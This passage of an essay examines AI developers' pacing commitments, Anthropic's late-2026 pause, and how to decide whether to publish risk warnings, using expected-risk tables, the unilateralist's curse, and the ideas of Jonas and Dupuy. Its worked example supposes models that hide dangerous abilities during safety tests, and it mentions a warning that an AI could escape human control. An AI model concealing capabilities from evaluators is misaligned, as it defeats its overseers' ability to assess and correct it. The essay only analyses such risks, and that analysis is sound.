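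Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause. Using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Williams and Freund admit that the change gives up the chance to jolt governments into action with a pause, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release of a model will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. OpenAI's statement in May that its framework still stood does not suggest that this has happened, though three months was a short time to judge by.

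### What the companies did next

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week training delay. The company had been listed on the stock market for eleven days, and he described the delays as costly.

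UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving over 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

These steps support both sides. Anthropic slowed down without a binding promise, as Karnofsky had said it still could. It also did so before its rivals agreed to show restraint, which the critics had said a leading company could do. By then, though, the attack on Hugging Face had changed the political climate that Karnofsky described in February.

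There is less evidence about whether a lone pause emboldens rivals. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. A company that saw Anthropic's delay purely as an opportunity would be unlikely to do that, but proposals are easy to make, and it will take months to learn whether OpenAI used the six weeks to gain ground. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, without waiting for Anthropic, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

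When he announced the delay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders cannot tell whether that condition has been met, because it is a belief held by the company, so the statement is less Odyssean than it sounds. Rivals also have little reason to plan around it, since the statement does not specify what evidence would change Anthropic's mind or how long a stop would last.

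Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a different order, in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Like Anthropic's old policy, this plan starts with restraint and relaxes it if others refuse to join. It would work best in a stag hunt. In a deadlock, the United States would lose part of its lead, although it would learn something about China's intentions.

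Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's example does enough good to justify the harm of staying at the front. He argues that the company's position encourages rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. Anthropic has at least begun to treat speed as a separate problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October roadmap Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of AI research by mid-January, the month the postponed training is due to begin.

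## How should one decide whether and how to publish a warning?

Suppose an AI developer discovers that a training method it shares with two rivals sometimes produces models that hide dangerous abilities during safety tests. The same experiments show that the method makes models much more capable. The developer puts the chance of a serious accident somewhere in the industry over the next two years at 10 per cent. Its researchers have written a report, and its directors must decide whether to publish it. They can work through five questions:

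1. Who could change the outcome? The two rivals could, and so could a regulator with the power to demand better tests. Newspaper readers mostly could not, except by putting pressure on the others.
2. What do these people believe now? If the rivals already know that the method hides dangerous abilities, the report will not frighten them, though they may still learn from it how well the method works.
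3. How would each of them react? The regulator might bring the developers together to agree on safeguards. The rivals might take part, or they might use the method more to avoid falling behind.
4. Would the information come out anyway? Rivals run similar experiments, and employees talk.
5. How else could the developer release it? It could tell only the regulator, for example, or leave out the results about capabilities.

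People's reactions to a warning are the hardest thing to estimate. White (2021), in *How models change the world and what we should do about it*, gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Under a rule that limits gatherings to two people, one person may see a different friend every night while another sees the same friend all month. Both obey the rule, but the first can spread the virus to far more people. What they do depends partly on how much published forecasts have worried them, so a forecaster who knew exactly what the government would order would still have to guess how people would behave.

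### Putting numbers on the reactions

Suppose the directors think that joint safeguards would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, and a rush to use the method would raise it to 16. They then estimate how likely publication is to lead to each response.

| What publication leads to | Chance | Risk of an accident | Chance × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safeguards | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Rivals speed up | 20% | 16% | 3.2% |
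| Nothing changes | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| **Expected risk** | | | **9.7%** |

Publication lowers the expected risk from 10 to 9.7 per cent, a warning effect of minus 0.3 percentage points. Safeguards would lower the risk by 5 points, so a 30 per cent chance of them lowers the expected risk by 1.5 points. A speed-up would raise the risk by 6 points, so publication does more harm than good if the chance of a speed-up is above 25 per cent (1.5 ÷ 6).

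A director should decide whether to publish based on the report's expected effect on risk, not on whether it is more likely to help than to hurt. If the chance of a speed-up were 26 per cent, the report would still be more likely to help, but it would slightly raise the expected risk, because a speed-up does more damage than the safeguards do good.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the news will come out anyway, with the same effects. Silence then leaves an expected risk of 0.8 × 9.7 + 0.2 × 10, or 9.76 per cent, and publishing lowers this by only 0.06 percentage points, to 9.7 per cent. But a leak may have different effects. If somebody posts the results about capabilities without the safety findings, the chance of safeguards might fall to 15 per cent and the chance of a speed-up might rise to 30 per cent. The risk after a leak would then be about 11 per cent, and publishing first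 would lower the expected risk by more than one percentage point compared with silence.

These figures cannot show that publishing is right. The directors have no record of similar reports, so they cannot tell whether the chance of a speed-up is 20 or 25 per cent. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 35 per cent, the warning effect could be anywhere from minus 0.9 to plus 0.6 points. The calculation also leaves out the developer's future credibility and whether people have a right to know about a danger that others are imposing on them.

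Cutting the chance of a speed-up from 20 to 10 per cent would lower the expected risk by 0.6 points, twice as much as publishing the report as it stands would. The directors would therefore probably do better to discuss which results to leave out than to keep arguing about whether to publish.

### Ways to release the information

Full publication reaches people who could help but whom the developer would not have thought to tell, and it lets outsiders check the evidence. It also reaches people who will misuse the information, and nobody can take it back. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Probably only four governments knew it at the time, and all had kept it secret. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that the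 staff thought secrecy was prolonging the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite, though they accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb.

Telling only the regulator would make both reactions less likely. If it gave a 15 per cent chance of joint safeguards and a 5 per cent chance of a speed-up, the expected risk would be 9.55 per cent, slightly lower than with full publication. But officials may do nothing. Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, complains that experts on climate and energy warned successive governments but not the public, for fear of causing panic, and that the governments ignored them.

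Private disclosure can also start a race. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided privately in colleagues who could build one. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

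Delaying a warning makes sense if a remedy is close. Suppose the developer needs six months to devise a test that exposes the hidden abilities, and the risk is spread evenly over the two years. Waiting loses a quarter of the benefit of any safeguards, but also avoids a quarter of the damage from any speed-up. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if having the test ready raises the chance of joint safeguards from 30 per cent to more than 32. The case for waiting is much weaker if nobody knows whether a remedy exists, or if a leak is likely in the meantime.

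Another option is conditional wording. White's example is a doctor who tells a patient that he will die within ten years unless he stops drinking and smoking. If he stops, nobody blames the doctor for not knowing exactly when he would otherwise have died. The developer could say that the risk is 10 per cent if nothing changes, 5 per cent with joint safeguards and 16 per cent if everyone hurries. This is more informative than a single figure, but readers may forget the conditions, as many did with the Imperial College estimate of 510,000 Covid deaths.

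A warning can also propose an action. Dupuy cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", that a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. This fits the evidence from tornado sirens and cigarette packets. In 1974 American microbiologists who worried about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, agreed to stop the research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. It probably helped that the scientists were restricting their own work. When a company proposes a remedy that would mainly restrain its competitors, readers are likely to argue about its motives instead.

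The developer can combine these methods. It could tell the regulator immediately, give its rivals the new test as soon as it works, and then publish the safety findings without the results about capabilities. It could also ask outsiders which details to remove. A group of scientific journals did something similar in the early 2000s. After publishing two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, they agreed to screen papers for material that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice before publishing it.

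### When several people could publish

Often several people have the same information, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues show that such a group will publish too often, even if every member wants what is best for everyone. Some members will overestimate the benefits of publishing and some will underestimate them, and the person with the highest estimate will go ahead even if the others disagree. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

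In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of publishing plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, the probability that at least one of N people publishes a warning with true value V is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose publishing would do harm, with a value of −1 on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of people's errors in estimating that value. One person acting alone would publish 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The table uses the same assumptions to compare four ways five people could decide.

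| How the five decide | Chance of publishing if it does harm (−1) | Chance of publishing if it does good (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the bias. They could do this by voting or by letting one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, though people are unlikely to adopt that rule. People who cannot consult one another can imagine that everyone else has decided against publishing, and ask whether they would still go ahead. In a version of the model where good and bad ideas are equally common, each of two people should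 publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

A vote may be impossible if explaining the question would reveal the secret. It also helps much less if all five people rely on the same faulty experiment. The people who hold the information may not be the only ones who deserve a vote, since the harm may fall on millions of others.

One person's silence also tends to achieve less when more people know. If fifty laboratories are about to find the same result, a researcher has more reason to distrust her own enthusiasm for publishing it, but her silence probably won't keep it secret. Her restraint is much more effective if the other laboratories have agreed to the same rule.

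### Why silence is convenient

Daniel Ellsberg is an awkward case for the principle of conformity. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the study presumably thought leaking it would be wrong, so he would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and concede that many advances began with people who defied their contemporaries. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them.

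Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have favoured Ellsberg. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries were too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have done good by offsetting that deference. This last reply is the most useful to someone deciding whether to publish, because it implies that the right correction depends on the pressures that person already faces. A scientist who will win fame by publishing first should probably be more hesitant, while an employee who will lose her job should probably be less hesitant.

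Companies often face the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. If researchers, lawyers, the press office, the finance department and the chief executive must all approve a report, any one of them can stop it, so the person with the lowest estimate of its value decides. According to the table, a group of five such people would block a useful warning 58 per cent of the time, even if all of them cared only about the public. Publication may also frighten customers or anger officials, and the approvers could easily mistake this harm to the company for harm to the public.

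Few people will blame the directors for a warning they did not publish, because outsiders will not know that it existed. The directors can check their motives by asking whether they would also want the report kept secret if a rival had made the same discovery about its own models. If they would want it published, their reason for secrecy is probably commercial. They can also write down their reason, set a date to review it, and show both to an outside evaluator who is free to disagree in public.

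### Giving prophecies of doom priority

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should consider expected reactions when choosing which forecasts to emphasise. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that where technology could destroy humanity or change it beyond recognition, prophecies of doom should take priority over prophecies of bliss. *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen, 2014) explains his reasons.

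Jonas starts from the fact that technology's power to change the future exceeds anyone's ability to predict it. People can recover from missing a benefit, but not from extinction. He therefore takes as an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He also thinks fear teaches people what they value, because they recognise what they do not want sooner than what they want. People readily fear a nuclear war that could kill them, but feel little about a slow disaster that will strike their descendants. Jonas therefore thinks they have a duty to imagine that disaster until it frightens them.

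Jonas hoped people would believe his warnings and so prove them wrong. The summary of his essay *The Heuristics of Fear* calls such a person a "Cassandra in reverse", because in Greek myth Cassandra foretells disasters accurately and nobody believes her. He thought it would be deeply unjust to mock alarmists when things turned out less badly than they had warned, because "to have been wrong may be their merit".

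His argument is a good reason to act on a small chance of catastrophe, but not to call the chance large. A 10 per cent risk of killing everyone is enough to justify stopping a project, and a developer can say so without claiming the risk is 60 per cent.

The priority rule also fails when each side has a prophecy of doom. One adviser may warn that the new AI system will escape human control, and another that a hostile country will build it first and rule the world. Both warnings involve a loss for all humanity, so the rule favours neither, and somebody still has to compare the probabilities. *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (Godard, 2006) makes a related criticism of assessments that look only at possible damage and give equal consideration to every unrefuted hypothesis. Jonas also assumes that fear leads to restraint, which is true in the river town but not at the bank.

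Jonas admitted that he was one-sided. He cited Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to, and he thought his contemporaries were too hopeful about technology. This is a fair reason to spend more time on dangers than on benefits, as long as each danger is described accurately.

He even wondered whether governments might have to persuade people to live more frugally with a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told for the good of the city. But he then suggested that the grim truth might inspire people too, and called this "the better hope in dark times". Dinneen argues that his talk of lies and benevolent tyranny was itself a warning, meant to frighten readers into changing their ways while they could still choose to.

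### Treating the catastrophe as fixed

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who builds on Jonas's work, thinks the main obstacle is that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany seemed both probable and impossible until it began in August 1914. Dupuy blames the way people picture the future as a path that keeps forking. Since some branches avoid the disaster, people easily assume that theirs will. He wants them to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, and to look back at the present as if the disaster had already happened.

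Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* illustrates this with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. People ask who has died, and he says that they have. They ask when it happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

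The carpenter's offer shows the difficulty with the proposal. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was never part of the future. Dupuy wants a forecast that stays true after people respond to it, and a forecast of certain catastrophe fails this test because people would prevent the catastrophe. He instead forecasts that they will prevent it "barring an accident". A small probability, ε, remains that their efforts will fail, and this danger keeps them trying. If ε were zero, they would have no future catastrophe to fear, and the warning would no longer motivate them.

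The point about the remaining danger is sensible, but ordinary probabilities can express it just as well. A town with good sandbags may know that its flood risk is 5 per cent and will rise to 30 per cent if it stops maintaining them. Dupuy rejects this description because it treats the flood and the escape as separate possible futures, whereas he thinks both belong to a single future that is partly indeterminate. He accepts that an ordinary preventive warning makes sense, since it only describes what would have happened without precautions, but he thinks it is too weak to make people act.

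*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) explains that Dupuy requires a theory of time only to be consistent and useful, not true, so it is fair to judge his proposal by its usefulness. One problem is that people who think their fate is settled may give up. Dupuy tries to avoid this by treating a moment after the catastrophe as fixed, rather than the catastrophe itself, but few members of the public would notice the difference.

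The proposal also works only if people respond together, and some would rather save themselves. *Diabolical Diagramming* repeats a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had invited to talk about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and the group spent much of the meeting discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. These men believed in the catastrophe as firmly as Dupuy wants people to, and that belief led them to plan their escape. Companies that expect a race to superintelligence may similarly try to win it.

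Dupuy offers no experiment showing that people act more readily when they regard a disaster as certain. In the road-salting experiment, by contrast, people were more willing to follow the advice when they were told the probability of frost. The parable does not settle the question either, because Noah's neighbours feared the flood but could also build an ark to escape it.

### Saying what one believes

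White takes a different view from both philosophers. She thinks it is fair to judge a model afterwards partly by whether it changed the world for the better. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) count changing the course of an epidemic as one way for a model to succeed. But White argues that nobody should design a model to push people in a chosen direction, because models are supposed to inform people about the world and people disagree about which outcomes are desirable.

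Her rule does not settle the case of the panicky bank, where the editor cannot use accuracy to choose between printing 10 and 90 per cent. Printing 10 to save the bank can be honest, but only if the editor expects readers to believe it. If depositors initially put the risk at 80 per cent and move only halfway towards the printed figure, they will end up at 45 per cent, and the true risk will be 40. The printed 10 per cent would still have reduced the risk, but it would be false. The editor could avoid this by reporting that the bank will probably survive if depositors leave their money in it, which is true whatever they believe.

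Usually there is only one accurate forecast, and the publisher has to decide whether to depart from it. The table uses the examples of the island and the river town again, where readers initially believe the risk is 4 per cent and fully believe any published figure they see.

| What the forecaster does | Risk of a petrol shortage | Risk of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 12% | 28% |
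| Softens the forecast to 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Publishes the accurate 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Exaggerates it to 40% | 30% | 10% |

Softening the forecast reduces the risk by 5 points on the island, and exaggerating it reduces the risk by 10 points in the town, so honesty leaves the risk higher in both places. A defender of honesty has to accept this, but can reply that the forecaster must know which kind of place it is to choose a lie that helps. Exaggerating on the island or softening in the town makes the harm more likely. The developer in the earlier example could not be sure whether its report would raise or lower the risk, so it has little basis for choosing a useful lie.

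A forecaster can usually get much of the same benefit honestly. The town's forecaster can publish 20 per cent and add that the risk will fall to 10 per cent if every household clears its drains. The island's forecaster can say nothing in public and ask the petrol stations to order more fuel.

Keeping quiet differs morally from giving a false figure. Drivers who hear nothing can still look for other evidence, but falsely telling them the risk is 10 per cent gives them a reason to stop looking. Softening a warning especially harms people who could have protected themselves. But silence can also deceive when a company publishes a risk report every few months and leaves out its most alarming result, because readers will assume there was nothing alarming to report. The company should at least say it has withheld something, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its assessment.

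Readers also learn to correct for exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster always triples her estimates, and readers learn to divide them by three. When she believes the risk is 10 per cent, she says 30 and they infer 10, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. When she believes it is 40 per cent, she can say at most 100, and they infer only 33.
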